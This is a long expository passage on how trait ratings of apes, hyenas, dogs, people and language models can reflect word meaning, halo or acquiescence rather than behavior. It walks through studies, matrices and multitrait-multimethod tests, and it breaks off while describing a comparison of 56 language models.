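The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade proposed the systematic distortion hypothesis, which holds that ratings of people reflect which trait words mean similar things. Shweder compared raters' reliance on word meaning to magical thinking, in which people expect a remedy to work because it resembles the disease. He and D'Andrade accepted that people differ in stable ways but doubted that these differences form broad traits.

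Researchers test the hypothesis with three matrices, or tables, that have one number for each pair of behavior categories. For the first matrix, observers code people's behavior as it happens, and researchers correlate the counts for each pair of categories. For the second, the same observers later rate the same people from memory, and researchers correlate the ratings. The third contains judgments of how similar the categories are in meaning. Eight categories form 28 pairs, so researchers can correlate the 28 numbers in one matrix with the 28 in another.

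Correlations between ratings of behaviors can differ greatly from correlations between counts of the same behaviors. In 1931, Theodore Newcomb published observations of 30 boys at a summer camp. Counts of how often a boy loudly expressed delight or disapproval correlated only .08 with counts of how much he talked at the table. In the observers' later ratings, the same two behaviors correlated .92.

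Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, give the averages from seven studies that Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed.

| Matrices compared | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Meaning and remembered ratings | .75 |
| Meaning and coded behavior | .26 |
| Coded behavior and remembered ratings | About .25 |

Applying the partial correlation formula from the study of dogs and their owners to these averages gives rough estimates. Holding meaning constant lowers the correlation between coded behavior and remembered ratings from .25 to about .09. Holding behavior constant lowers the correlation between meaning and ratings only from .75 to about .73. If the counts are a good record of behavior, the raters seem to have learned very little from watching about which behaviors go together.

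### When one act fits several words

Romer and Revelle doubted that the counts were a good record of behavior. An observer who codes behavior usually picks the category that fits an act best, scores it 1, and scores all the others 0. If a hyena drives another away from a carcass, the observer might record "dominant" and therefore not "arrogant", although the act is arguably both. When the same observer later rates the hyena from memory, they score it on every trait word.

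Suppose eight categories form a circle: dominant, arrogant, cold, introverted, submissive, unassuming, warm and extraverted. Neighbors are similar in meaning and categories on opposite sides are opposites. An observer sees one act of each kind and picks the best category each time. Every pair of categories then has a correlation of −1/7, or −.14, so dominant is as weakly related to arrogant as it is to submissive. (With *n* categories, the correlation is −1/(*n* − 1), which approaches zero as categories are added.)

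If the observer instead scores each act on all eight categories, a dominant act might get 2 for dominant, 1 for each neighbor, 0 for the next two, −1 for the two after that and −2 for submissive. Neighboring categories now correlate .67 and opposite ones −1.00. The acts are the same, so the difference in correlations comes only from the scoring. Recording more acts would not remove the difference if each individual behaves consistently.

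Romer and Revelle tested whether this could produce the pattern Shweder and D'Andrade had found. They invented eight men, each with one of the eight traits, and described each man in four sentences such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting." Eight graduate students read the 32 sentences on a screen. Four of them chose the best category for each sentence, and the other four scored each sentence from 1 to 7 on all eight categories. All the students then rated the men from memory on the same eight scales.

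| Matrices compared | Students who chose one category | Students who scored all categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning and remembered ratings | .67 | .63 |
| Meaning and immediate record | .40 | .71 |
| Immediate record and remembered ratings | .45 | .91 |

The students who chose one category reproduced the usual evidence for systematic distortion. The match between the immediate and remembered matrices was .45 for these students and .91 for those who scored every category. In the second group, word meaning was related to the immediate record at least as strongly as to memory. With the immediate record held constant, the correlation between meaning and memory is about .60 in the first group and close to zero in the second, so memory added no further influence of word meaning in the second group. Random error does not explain the difference, because both kinds of immediate record were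 about equally reliable (.85 and .91).

Each condition had only four students, and the invented men were unusually consistent. The sentences also described the men in trait words, so a student who read that Rick was self-confident did not have to work out what his behavior meant, the way a keeper watching a chimpanzee must. The correlation of .91 may therefore show that students interpreted the same words in the same way twice.

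One student in the second group remembered the men poorly. The student's immediate and remembered scores correlated only .11, but the two matrices correlated .92. The student may have confused Rick with Roy but still assumed that whichever man was dominant was also arrogant. Similarly, a group of keepers could produce the usual dimensions of chimpanzee personality while being wrong about many of the chimpanzees.

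Romer and Revelle showed that choosing a single category can hide a real overlap between words. But two words can go together either because they describe the same act or because animals that do one thing also tend to do another. Driving a rival from a carcass is both dominant and arrogant by definition. Scoring every act on every word does not show whether hyenas that drive off rivals also explore new objects, which is an empirical question. Romer and Revelle's ideal procedure comes closer to answering it, because each observer would watch for only one kind of behavior and score it continuously, so no observer could infer one score from another. They thought this might be utopian.

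In a 1980 study that used videotapes of four family members, Shweder and D'Andrade had let observers choose more than one category. "Advise" and "suggest" still correlated .00 in the immediate codes and .51 in the remembered ratings. Romer and Revelle suspected that observers had continued to use one category at a time. The small sample is also a problem because the researchers used a rank correlation, which can take only seven values from −1 to 1 with four people and no ties. It can change by .33 if two people swap places in the order. A matrix of such unstable correlations would match the other matrices poorly even if the raters had remembered everything correctly.

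### Adjectives and verbs

Semin and Greenslade thought the effect depended on the kind of word. A verb such as "laugh" or "criticize" refers to something a person does in a particular situation, and the same person can agree and disagree within a few minutes. People use an adjective such as "honest" to interpret behavior, and part of its meaning comes from its relation to other adjectives, such as "dishonest".

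Researchers asked 225 students in Mannheim to imagine a typical extravert, a typical introvert or simply "a person" in a pub, at a seminar, at an ice hockey match, at a demonstration or in everyday life. Fifteen students imagined each combination of person and setting. The students estimated how often the person would do ten things, including joke, smoke and show off, and how well six adjectives, including "reserved" and "talkative", described the person. Another 30 students judged how similar the words were in meaning.

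Similarity of meaning correlated .83 on average with the pattern in the adjective ratings and only .24 with the pattern in the verb ratings. Squared, these correlations show that it explained 69 percent of the variance for adjectives and 6 percent for verbs. The verb estimates also changed more with the setting.

However, nobody in the study had observed any behavior, so it cannot show that the verb ratings were more accurate. Each correlation also came from 15 students imagining the same kind of person in the same setting, so it measures how raters' opinions go together. For example, it shows whether the students who rated a typical extravert as livelier also rated that extravert as more talkative. The pattern might be different if the same students described 15 real people.

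Still, the result gives a reason to include acts in animal questionnaires. A keeper can rate how often a macaque slaps others when it dislikes something without first deciding whether it is impulsive. As described earlier, raters agree about equally well on acts and trait adjectives, so researchers would lose little consensus by using acts. Uher and Asendorpf compared both kinds of rating with great apes' recorded behavior and concluded that ratings of behavior predicted it best. For most traits, these ratings also accounted for the link between the adjective ratings and the apes' recorded behavior.

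Each act, however, covers only a small part of a trait. An ape may be impulsive in ways the questionnaire does not include, or live in an enclosure where it cannot perform the act. Researchers can instead define each adjective with examples of behavior, as King and Figueredo did, but a keeper who believes that fearful animals are also timid can still copy the score from one adjective to the other.

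### The same words in different species

Weiss points out that ratings of different species on the same words produce different dimensions, which should not happen if word meaning alone determined which traits go together. Chimpanzees have a large dominance dimension that combines words from several human traits. For instance, it groups "assertive", part of extraversion in people, with a low score on "fearful", part of neuroticism. Orangutans have an intellect dimension that combines parts of openness and conscientiousness. Although the questionnaires took most of their words from research on the Big Five, neither species showed only the five human dimensions.

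*A Human Model for Primate Personality* (Weiss, 2017) adds that chimpanzees in zoos, a sanctuary and a research center have similar sets of dimensions, and that the raters' culture seems to make little difference. The similarity across cultures is weaker evidence than the similarity across settings, because a good translation of the trait words preserves their similarities in meaning. Raters could also have a different theory for each species, expecting an assertive chimpanzee to be fearless but not expecting the same of an assertive orangutan.

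Differences between species may also come from small samples or the method of analysis. In the Gombe study, Weiss and colleagues got different dimensions depending on whether they used factor analysis or principal components analysis, two methods of grouping correlated items, and whether they allowed the dimensions to correlate. One version produced four dimensions that somewhat resembled those from earlier chimpanzee studies.

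Recorded behavior is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a keeper's overall impression. Weiss cites a study of Hanuman langurs in which ratings and behavioral observations produced similar dimensions. In crested macaques and bonobos, dimensions from observed behavior also resemble what he would expect from ratings of those or related species. But resemblance is partly a matter of judgment, especially when the ratings and observations come from different studies. It would be more convincing to calculate how closely the rating and behavior matrices match for the same animals, and then to hold word meaning constant.

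Researchers who study humans can also test this with twins. If people's ratings of their own sociability predict their twins' ratings of their own cheerfulness, neither twin can have produced the correlation by copying an answer from one trait to the other. A stronger correlation in identical twins than in fraternal twins would suggest that the two traits share genetic influences. Weiss says that twin studies support this genetic explanation of the human personality dimensions, but that primate researchers do not have such data.

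### Separating differences between keepers from differences between apes

In *All too human?*, Weiss, Inoue-Murayama and colleagues (2012) tested whether the dimensions of chimpanzee and orangutan personality came from the raters. According to Warwicker's *Chimps' personalities are like people's, study says*, about 230 people at zoos and research centers in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan had rated the apes on 40 to 50 items.

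Suppose two keepers rate four orangutans on two words.

| Orangutan | First keeper: curious | First keeper: playful | Second keeper: curious | Second keeper: playful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Across all eight pairs of scores, curious and playful correlate .50, but only because the first keeper gives higher scores than the second on both words. If we subtract each keeper's average for each word, only the differences between the orangutans remain, and the correlation falls to zero, so orangutans rated more curious do not tend to be rated more playful. If we instead subtract each orangutan's average for each word, only the difference between the keepers remains, and the correlation is 1.00.

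Weiss and colleagues did both calculations with the real ratings. When they removed the differences between raters, including differences on particular items, they found the same dimensions as earlier studies. For chimpanzees, these were dominance and five dimensions similar to the human Big Five. For orangutans, they were extraversion, dominance, neuroticism, agreeableness and intellect. When they removed the differences between animals, they found different dimensions. A third analysis looked for dimensions in the differences between animals without assuming any pattern in the differences between raters. Its results were also similar to the published ones.

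This is good evidence that the usual dimensions do not come from some keepers giving higher scores than others on certain groups of words. It is weaker evidence that they do not come from a belief all the keepers share. Suppose both keepers in the example notice only how curious each orangutan is and give it the same score for playful as for curious. Orangutans A and B then get high scores on both words, and C and D get low scores on both. Subtracting each keeper's average does not change this pattern, and the correlation is 1.00 even though the keepers never looked at how playful the animals were.

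Weiss and colleagues' second result partly answers this objection. A keeper who believes that curious animals are playful, and who thinks orangutans in general are very curious, should also rate them as very playful. Ratings of curiosity and playfulness would then be correlated across keepers as well as across animals, so we might expect both analyses to find similar dimensions, but they did not. However, the differences between keepers may mostly reflect leniency or a preference for the ends of the scale, which could hide the effect of their beliefs.

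Raters can agree about behavior they have not seen. At the summer camp Newcomb studied, observers' ratings had a reliability of .64 for behaviors that only one observer or none had recorded, such as a boy making his bed, and .71 for behaviors that many had recorded. Newcomb thought this cast doubt on all the ratings. Romer and Revelle reply that inferring unseen behavior from seen behavior is reasonable if people are consistent, and that Newcomb had no data to show whether the guesses were wrong. Agreement between keepers also can't show whether they saw an orangutan behave playfully or inferred that it was playful because it was curious.

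A better test would be to ask some keepers only about curiosity and others only about playfulness, so that no keeper could copy one answer to the other. A third group would record how often the orangutans play. If the keepers had inferred playfulness from curiosity, their playfulness ratings would follow the curiosity ratings more closely than the recorded play.

### How much the text of a questionnaire predicts

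Researchers can now measure similarity of meaning without human judges by using an embedding model, a language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, compared the text similarity of 50 Big Five questionnaire items with 874,434 people's answers to them. The similarity of two items correlated .46 with how strongly their answers correlated, so text similarity explained about 21 percent of the variation in answer correlations across pairs of items.

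They also collected results from earlier studies.

| Study | What the researchers predicted from text | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arnulf and colleagues (2014) | Correlations between items in organizational surveys | 47 to 79 percent of variance |
| Arnulf and colleagues (2014) | Correlations between items in a five-factor personality questionnaire | Almost nothing |
| Feraco and Toffalini (2025) | Correlations between items in a questionnaire on character strengths | *r* = .67 |
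| Hommel and Arslan (2025) | Correlations between single items | *r* = .59 |
| Hommel and Arslan (2025) | Correlations between whole scales | *r* = .84 |

Hommel and Arslan's results come from a model trained on correlations between people's answers to other items, not from text similarity alone. The model may therefore have learned facts about people as well as the meanings of sentences. They tested it on new items and adjusted the results for sampling error. Arnulf and colleagues used older methods that mostly represented single words, which may be one reason they could predict so little about personality.

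The choice of model also affects the result. Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*, tested 12 models that read two items together and estimate their similarity. Using 502 people's answers to two personality questionnaires, they correlated the traits in one with the traits in the other. Similarity explained between almost none and 37 percent of the variation in the strength of these correlations, depending on the model and on whether it read the items in German or English.

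Embedding models are also poor at recognizing opposites. One widely used model gave "I am the life of the party" a similarity of .35 to "I keep in the background" and .32 to "I make friends easily", even though people answer the first two statements in opposite ways. Text similarity can therefore underestimate how much of the pattern in people's answers a careful reader of the questionnaire could predict.

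Statements with similar meanings often describe the same behavior, so people who behave that way should agree with all of them. A high correlation between meaning and answers therefore does not mean that the traits are only words. Uher, whom Yanitski and Westbury also discuss, is more critical. She argues that ratings are judgments about statements and that psychologists mistake them for measurements of the things the statements describe.

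Cases in which people's answers depart from the wording are more informative. In a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms, insomnia and physical complaints formed one dimension in people's answers but not in the text, so the link probably comes from people's experience. An equivalent finding in animals would be two traits that go together in a species even though a reader of the questionnaire would not expect them to.

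### Language models can tell what an item measures

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied whether the pattern in a language model's questionnaire answers also appears when it replies to users. They gave eight open models questionnaires on the Big Five and on personal values, such as benevolence and power. They also used 104 real questions and dilemmas, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had said how close each reply was to their own thinking, and researchers had used those people's questionnaire scores to link the replies to traits and values.

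Song and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write each reply. They then measured what share of the variation in a model's scores depended on which trait or value an item or reply belonged to. This share is high if, for example, a model gives similar answers to all the agreeableness items and different answers to the neuroticism items.

| Scores | Average share explained | Share expected by chance |
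| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to the Big Five questionnaire | .49 | .09 |
| Answers to the values questionnaire | .53 | .23 |
| Probabilities of replies linked to values | .04 | .04 |

The probabilities of replies linked to the Big Five also showed no more structure than would be expected by chance. The questionnaires and the replies often ranked a model's traits differently. On average, a model's ranking of the Big Five traits correlated .77 between a long and a short questionnaire, but only .26 and .11 between the questionnaires and the replies.

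Song and colleagues then asked models whether particular items measured particular traits or values. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed items and false alarms. The average was .83 for the longer Big Five questionnaire but only .09 for the replies. A statement about having "a forgiving nature" clearly concerns agreeableness, but the trait is much harder to see in a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

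To test whether these clues helped cause the pattern, the researchers rewrote the questionnaires. "Is talkative", for instance, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share explained for the Big Five fell from .49 to .24, with a drop in all eight models. For values, the decrease from .53 to .43 was less certain. The structure that remained may have come from real tendencies or from remaining clues, since models could still often identify the rewritten items.

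Training models to follow instructions seems to strengthen the effect. In four pairs of models, the share explained on the original values questionnaire rose from .42 before this training to .61 after it, while on the rewritten questionnaire it stayed at about .45. The Big Five results showed no consistent equivalent.

The replies may have been a poor measure. Song and colleagues checked this with ratings from people, which did show a structure for values, with a share of .084 where chance would give .023. The replies can therefore reveal at least some differences. This check was for values, so it is less informative about the Big Five. The researchers also scored replies from other sources, and a model might behave more consistently when it writes its own. Longer replies are less probable because they contain more words, but correcting for length did not remove the gap between the two methods'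 rankings.

The structure in this study also differs from that in ape studies. Song and colleagues looked at whether one model gave similar scores to items for the same trait, whereas ape researchers look at whether individuals that score higher than others on one item also score higher on another. A model can give similar scores to all the items for a trait without differing from any other model.

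### How to detect a trait structure without matching behavior

A model could reproduce the human pattern across subjects as well. Suppose a researcher creates 100 personas and tells each one how organized it is. The model was trained on many descriptions of organized people, so personas described as organized agree that they keep a tidy desk and follow a schedule, and personas described as disorganized disagree with both. The two answers correlate strongly across the 100 personas. But if the researcher asks each persona to plan a trip, training to be helpful may lead all of them to write equally tidy itineraries. The questionnaire would then show differences in conscientiousness that don't appear in the plans.

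Song and colleagues found a related gap when they told seven models to take on a demographic role, such as a person over 80 or a left-wing voter. They compared the direction in which the models' values changed with the differences between real groups in a European survey, using a measure where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The average was .60 for the longer values questionnaire and −.03 for the replies. The roles changed which replies were probable, but these changes did not match the differences between the real groups.

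Researchers can use Shweder and D'Andrade's three matrices to look for such gaps. They would choose some acts and record how often each model performs them in ordinary tasks that do not mention traits. The models would also answer a questionnaire about the same acts, or raters would score them from transcripts. An embedding model or a group of people would rate how similar the acts are in meaning. If the questionnaire matrix closely matches the meaning matrix but hardly matches the behavior matrix after controlling for meaning, its structure probably comes from the text.

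The most useful pairs of acts are those that may occur together more or less often than their meanings suggest. Apologizing and correcting a mistake sound related, but a chatbot may apologize every time a user complains and then repeat the error. If raters see only some of its apologies and assume that it also corrects itself, their ratings of the two acts will correlate even though the recorded acts do not.

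Romer and Revelle's ideal of one observer for each kind of behavior is much easier to achieve when studying language models than when studying hyenas. One judge can count only apologies and another only corrections, from the same transcripts and without seeing each other's results. If the judges are language models, the researcher can have them score each act in a new conversation, so that one score cannot influence the next. People should check a sample, because separate judges could still share a wrong idea of what counts as a correction.

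The study also needs enough models that differ from one another. With only eight, each correlation between acts would be so uncertain that a real pattern could look like noise, as it could with four family members. The researcher could split the transcripts in half and compare the two behavior matrices to see how much of the pattern depends on which conversations were recorded. To see how much depends on the choice of models, the researcher would need to repeat the comparison with other models.

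## Can the ratings tell one trait from another?

Raters can tell some traits apart, but a general impression of the subject often affects several of their ratings at once. The best test is to measure several traits in several ways, which few animal studies have done. When researchers give one large language model many different descriptions of a person and have it answer questionnaires under each, its answers can largely separate the Big Five traits. When they compare different models without such descriptions, the traits tend to be hard to separate, and much of the difference between models comes from how readily they agree with statements regardless of content.

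A keeper who is fond of a chimpanzee may rate it as bold, sociable and clever. If the other keepers are fond of it too, their ratings will agree and may stay stable for years. The chimpanzee would then seem to have three traits, although the keepers had made only one judgment, that they liked it. Words that overlap in meaning can have a similar effect, but liking can also raise scores on words that have little in common.

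### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a good measure needs two kinds of evidence. *Convergent validity* is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, and *discriminant validity* is a low correlation between measures of traits that should differ. If a boldness test correlates as strongly with sociability tests as with other boldness tests, it does not measure boldness in particular.

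Every score depends partly on the trait and partly on how the researcher measured it. The second part is *method variance*, and separating it from the first takes at least two traits and two methods. Suppose keepers rate 100 chimpanzees for boldness and sociability. Observers who do not know the ratings record how quickly each chimpanzee touches a new object and how much time it spends close to others. The four measures might correlate like this:

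| | Rated boldness | Rated sociability | Recorded boldness | Recorded sociability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated boldness | (.80) | | | |
| Rated sociability | .20 | (.80) | | |
| Recorded boldness | .50 | .10 | (.75) | |
| Recorded sociability | .15 | .45 | .10 | (.70) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities. The next table gives Campbell and Fiske's names for the parts of the matrix, with a real example they took from a 1956 study by Mayo. Peers rated the intelligence and effort of 166 people, and Mayo also had an objective measure of each trait.

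| Part of the matrix | What the two scores share | Chimpanzees (invented) | Mayo's study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability diagonal | Trait and method | .70 to .80 | .84 and .85 (ratings only) |
| Validity diagonal | Trait | .50 and .45 | .46 and .40 |
| Heterotrait-monomethod triangles | Method | .20 and .10 | .66 and .10 |
| Heterotrait-heteromethod triangles | Neither | .15 and .10 | .46 and .29 |

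Campbell and Fiske set four rules. The correlations on the validity diagonal, where the traits match, should be clearly above zero. Each should be higher than the correlations in its row and column that share neither trait nor method. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Finally, the pattern of correlations among the traits should be the same whichever methods the researcher uses. The last rule needs at least three traits, because two traits have only one correlation between them.

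The chimpanzee ratings satisfy the first three rules. The matching correlations (.50 and .45) are well above zero. They are also higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods (.15 and .10) and between different traits measured by the same method (.20 and .10).

Mayo's matching correlations look almost as good, but the ratings fail the second and third rules. Rated intelligence correlates .46 with both measured intelligence and measured effort. It predicts measured effort better than rated effort does (.40). The two ratings correlate .66, although the objective measures correlate only .10. The peers may have seen someone work hard and concluded that the person was clever. They still distinguished the traits somewhat, since two ratings of the same trait would have correlated about .84, given their reliabilities.

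Even in the better ratings of people, one rater's score for a trait sometimes correlates more strongly with another rater's score for a different trait than with their score for the same trait. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed ratings of 124 clinical psychology students made by staff, by three teammates who had lived with them for six days, and by the students themselves. Students' self-ratings correlated with their teammates' ratings at .46 for "assertive" and .43 for "talkative". But self-ratings for "assertive" correlated at .48 with teammates' ratings for "talkative". Campbell and Fiske still thought these data were typical of the best personality ratings available at the time.

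The methods should be as different as possible. Two keepers who fill in the same form are using nearly the same method, so their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. A keeper's rating and a stopwatch measurement of behavior have much less in common, so agreement between them is better evidence of validity.

Judging the matrix by eye can mislead when measures are unreliable or samples are small. With 20 animals, a correlation of .50 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about .07 to .77, so a matching correlation can easily fall below a non-matching one by chance. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the original rules but use several items for each measure, which lets them estimate the correlations without measurement error. They then test whether the matching correlations are significantly higher than the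 non-matching ones.

### Halo

*Halo* is the effect of one general good or bad impression on ratings of many traits. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, citing a correlation of .63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices. He thought this was unreasonably high, but Campbell and Fiske point out that a second method is needed to show that the raters caused the correlation.

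Suppose boldness and sociability are unrelated in chimpanzees, and a keeper raises both of an animal's scores by the same amount, depending on how much the keeper likes it. If this liking is unrelated to either trait and the amount added has three times the variance of each trait, it makes up three quarters of the variance in each rating, and the two ratings correlate .75. Each rating still correlates .50 with a perfect record of its own trait and zero with a record of the other, so the ratings pass the second rule but fail the third. Mayo's ratings failed both, which suggests that the peers' general impression depended partly on the traits themselves.

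Researchers can look for halo without recording behavior if they treat each rater as a separate method. If one keeper's boldness ratings correlate with that keeper's sociability ratings but not with another keeper's, the link probably comes from the first keeper's likes and dislikes. This comparison can't detect halo that the keepers share, such as affection for a popular ape.

### Agreeing with every statement

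*Acquiescence* is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Questionnaire writers can detect it with reverse-worded items. Agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates higher neuroticism, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates lower neuroticism, so a person who strongly agrees with one should disagree with the other. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

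Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this as an equation. Let *θ* be the respondent's trait level, *b* a bias toward the high or low end of the scale, and *m* the midpoint of the scale. Apart from random error, the respondent's average answers are

direct items: *F* = *θ* + *b*

reverse-worded items: *R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*.

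The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, and the bias moves them in the same direction. The trait is therefore *θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2, and the bias is *b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*. On a scale from 1 to 5, three respondents might answer as follows.

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Neuroticism (*θ*) | Bias (*b*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worrier | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
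| Calm person | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Respondent who agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |

Before averaging the items, researchers flip the answers to the reverse-worded ones, so that 5 becomes 1. If a share *p* of the items is reverse-worded, the final score is *θ* + (1 − 2*p*)*b*. On a neuroticism questionnaire, the respondent who agrees with everything therefore scores 5 (very neurotic) if no items are reverse-worded, 3 if half are, and 1 (very calm) if all are.

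The bias also makes different traits appear related. Suppose two unrelated traits each have a questionnaire with no reverse-worded items, and respondents have the same bias on both. Apart from random error, the correlation between the two scores will equal the share of their variance that comes from the bias. If the bias accounts for 85 percent of the variance, the correlation is .85. If each questionnaire has equal numbers of direct and reverse-worded items, the correlation is zero.

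Animal researchers can use opposite trait words in the same way. The two neuroticism items kept in the Gombe study, "stable" and "excitable", are scored in opposite directions, so an assistant who rated some chimpanzees high on everything would not make them look neurotic.

### Giving the answer that looks good

Reverse-worded items do not expose *socially desirable answering*, choosing answers that make a good impression. A respondent who wants to look good will deny worrying and claim to keep cool. Because these answers are consistent, the equation gives a low neuroticism score and shows no bias. If some respondents do this more than others, their agreeableness and conscientiousness scores will rise together and their neuroticism scores will fall.

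The clinical psychology students tended to rate themselves favorably, so their self-ratings varied less from student to student. Dog owners may similarly want their dogs to look good. A researcher can compare an owner's ratings with those of observers who have no stake in the dog, or choose items for which every answer is equally flattering.

### Rats, hyenas and dogs

One early animal matrix comes from a 1937 study by Anderson, whose data Campbell and Fiske reprinted. Anderson measured hunger, thirst and sex drive in male rats with an obstruction box and an activity wheel. These are drives rather than personality traits, and both methods record behavior instead of ratings, but telling the drives apart is the same problem as telling traits apart.

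| Measure in the activity wheel | Hunger in the box | Thirst in the box | Sex drive in the box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunger | .48 | .31 | .37 |
| Thirst | .35 | .33 | .43 |
| Sex drive | .31 | .37 | .44 |

The matching correlations average .42 and the others .36. Hunger passes the second rule, because its matching correlation of .48 is higher than everything else in its row and column. Thirst fails, because thirst in the wheel correlates more strongly with sex drive in the box (.43) than with thirst in the box (.33). The result for sex drive is harder to interpret, because Anderson measured it in one apparatus before the rats had an opportunity for sex and in the other afterwards.

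When measured with the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated .87, about as highly as repeated measurements of hunger (.83) or thirst (.92). Some rats may have run more than others whether they were hungry or thirsty. A researcher who had used only the wheel could have concluded that hunger and thirst were a single drive.

Full matrices were still rare in animal personality research decades later, as Uher and Asendorpf noted for primates in 2008. Researchers more often have only part of one. They rate many traits, use factor analysis to group the ratings into dimensions, and compare one or two dimensions with an outside measure.

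Grouping the ratings cannot rule out a halo effect, because all the scores come from one method. Some forms of factor analysis also require the dimensions to be uncorrelated, so a correlation of zero between two dimensions is not evidence that the keepers told them apart.

An outside measure is more useful if the researcher compares it with ratings of several traits. In Gosling's hyenas, dominance was closely related to ratings of Assertiveness but not Excitability, so the observers had not given high-ranking hyenas high scores on everything. But the study would also need an outside measure of excitability to show that the observers judged that trait correctly.

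Dogs' scores also seem to contain method variance, since Fratkin and colleagues found them more consistent when researchers repeated a test than when they used a different test of the same trait. This comparison does not show whether the tests can tell traits apart, because it does not measure how highly a test of one trait, such as fearfulness, correlates with a test of another, such as sociability.

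### One model with 1,250 descriptions

The best-known evidence that language models can distinguish between traits comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, which served as the two methods.

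A model that answers each questionnaire once provides only one pair of scores per trait, which is not enough for a correlation. The researchers therefore asked each model to answer as 50 different people, each described in a short biography with details such as "I like to remodel homes" or a favorite holiday. They combined the biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which gave 1,250 profiles per model (50 × 5 × 5). Each profile answered both questionnaires, one item at a time, so the researchers could correlate the scores across profiles.

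The analysis averaged each model's five matching correlations, such as the one between extraversion scores on the two questionnaires. It then calculated how far these exceeded the non-matching correlations, ignoring minus signs, and required an average gap of at least .40.

| Model | Average matching correlation | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | .00 | −.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .09 |
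| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .82 | .39 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 |

Five of the 18 models reached .40. All five had been trained to follow instructions, and none of the six models without that training came close. High matching correlations are not enough. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on the two questionnaires agreed very well, but its non-matching correlations averaged about .56 in size. Even for GPT-4o, they averaged about .42, while the researchers describe the human Big Five as only weakly correlated.

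Two questionnaires are similar methods, especially when the same model answers both. The model may identify "I am the life of the party" and "I see myself as someone who is talkative" as measures of the same trait, as the models in Song and colleagues' study often did. There were also only 50 biographies, and the other variation came from changes in wording. A wording that raised answers on both questionnaires would have increased the correlations between them. The required gap partly guards against this, because such a wording would also increase many of the non-matching correlations.

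The result shows that some models can use a few biographical details to produce similar personality profiles on two questionnaires. The researchers calculated each correlation within one model, so the correlations are not evidence that GPT-4o differs from Llama 2-Chat in extraversion.

Results from other studies of personas conflict. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) found strong agreement between personas' scores on dimensions the researchers had derived from trait words and their scores on a 100-item questionnaire. But in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, answers from prompted personas did not separate into the five human factors. The studies used different models, personas and tests. A model's total scores can also agree between two questionnaires even if its answers to single items do not form five clear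 groups.

### Repeated runs of one model

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2025), in *Cognitive phantoms in large language models through the lens of latent variables*, looked for human personality dimensions in models without personas. They collected about 400 runs from each of three GPT models, varying the temperature between runs, and compared the answers with those of 365 people in Britain. They used two questionnaires, one measuring six broad traits, including honesty-humility, and the other measuring four "dark" traits, such as sadistic cruelty.

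In people, honesty-humility correlated negatively with the dark traits, as theory predicts, with correlations between −.33 and −.57. In GPT-4, the correlations were between −.22 and −.24. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, they were positive, at .40 or .41, so runs that scored higher on honesty-humility also tended to score higher on psychopathy. GPT-4 Turbo gave the lowest possible answer to every item on sadistic cruelty in all 401 runs, so no correlation could be calculated for that trait.

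Factor analysis of GPT-4's answers to the six-trait questionnaire did not recover the human dimensions, although a researcher who looked only at its total scores might have concluded that the questionnaires worked. For both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items. This would happen if some runs agreed with statements more readily than others, because reverse-scoring gives those runs lower scores on all of these items.

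However, 400 runs of GPT-4 are more like 400 ratings of one chimpanzee than ratings of 400 chimpanzees. Every run uses the same weights and prompt, so the runs differ only through temperature and chance. We would not expect chance variation in one chimpanzee's behavior to reveal the dimensions on which chimpanzees differ. Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population, but they acknowledge that a model may be more like an individual, and that no questionnaire can be validated on a single individual.

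### Differences between models

Meyer and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each of 56 models as one respondent and comparing them with 20,993 people. The models and people answered the same 300-item Big Five questionnaire, in which 40 to 60 percent of the items for each trait are reverse-worded. The researchers correlated respondents' averages on the direct items with their averages on the reverse-worded items, before reversing the scores on any items. This correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias.

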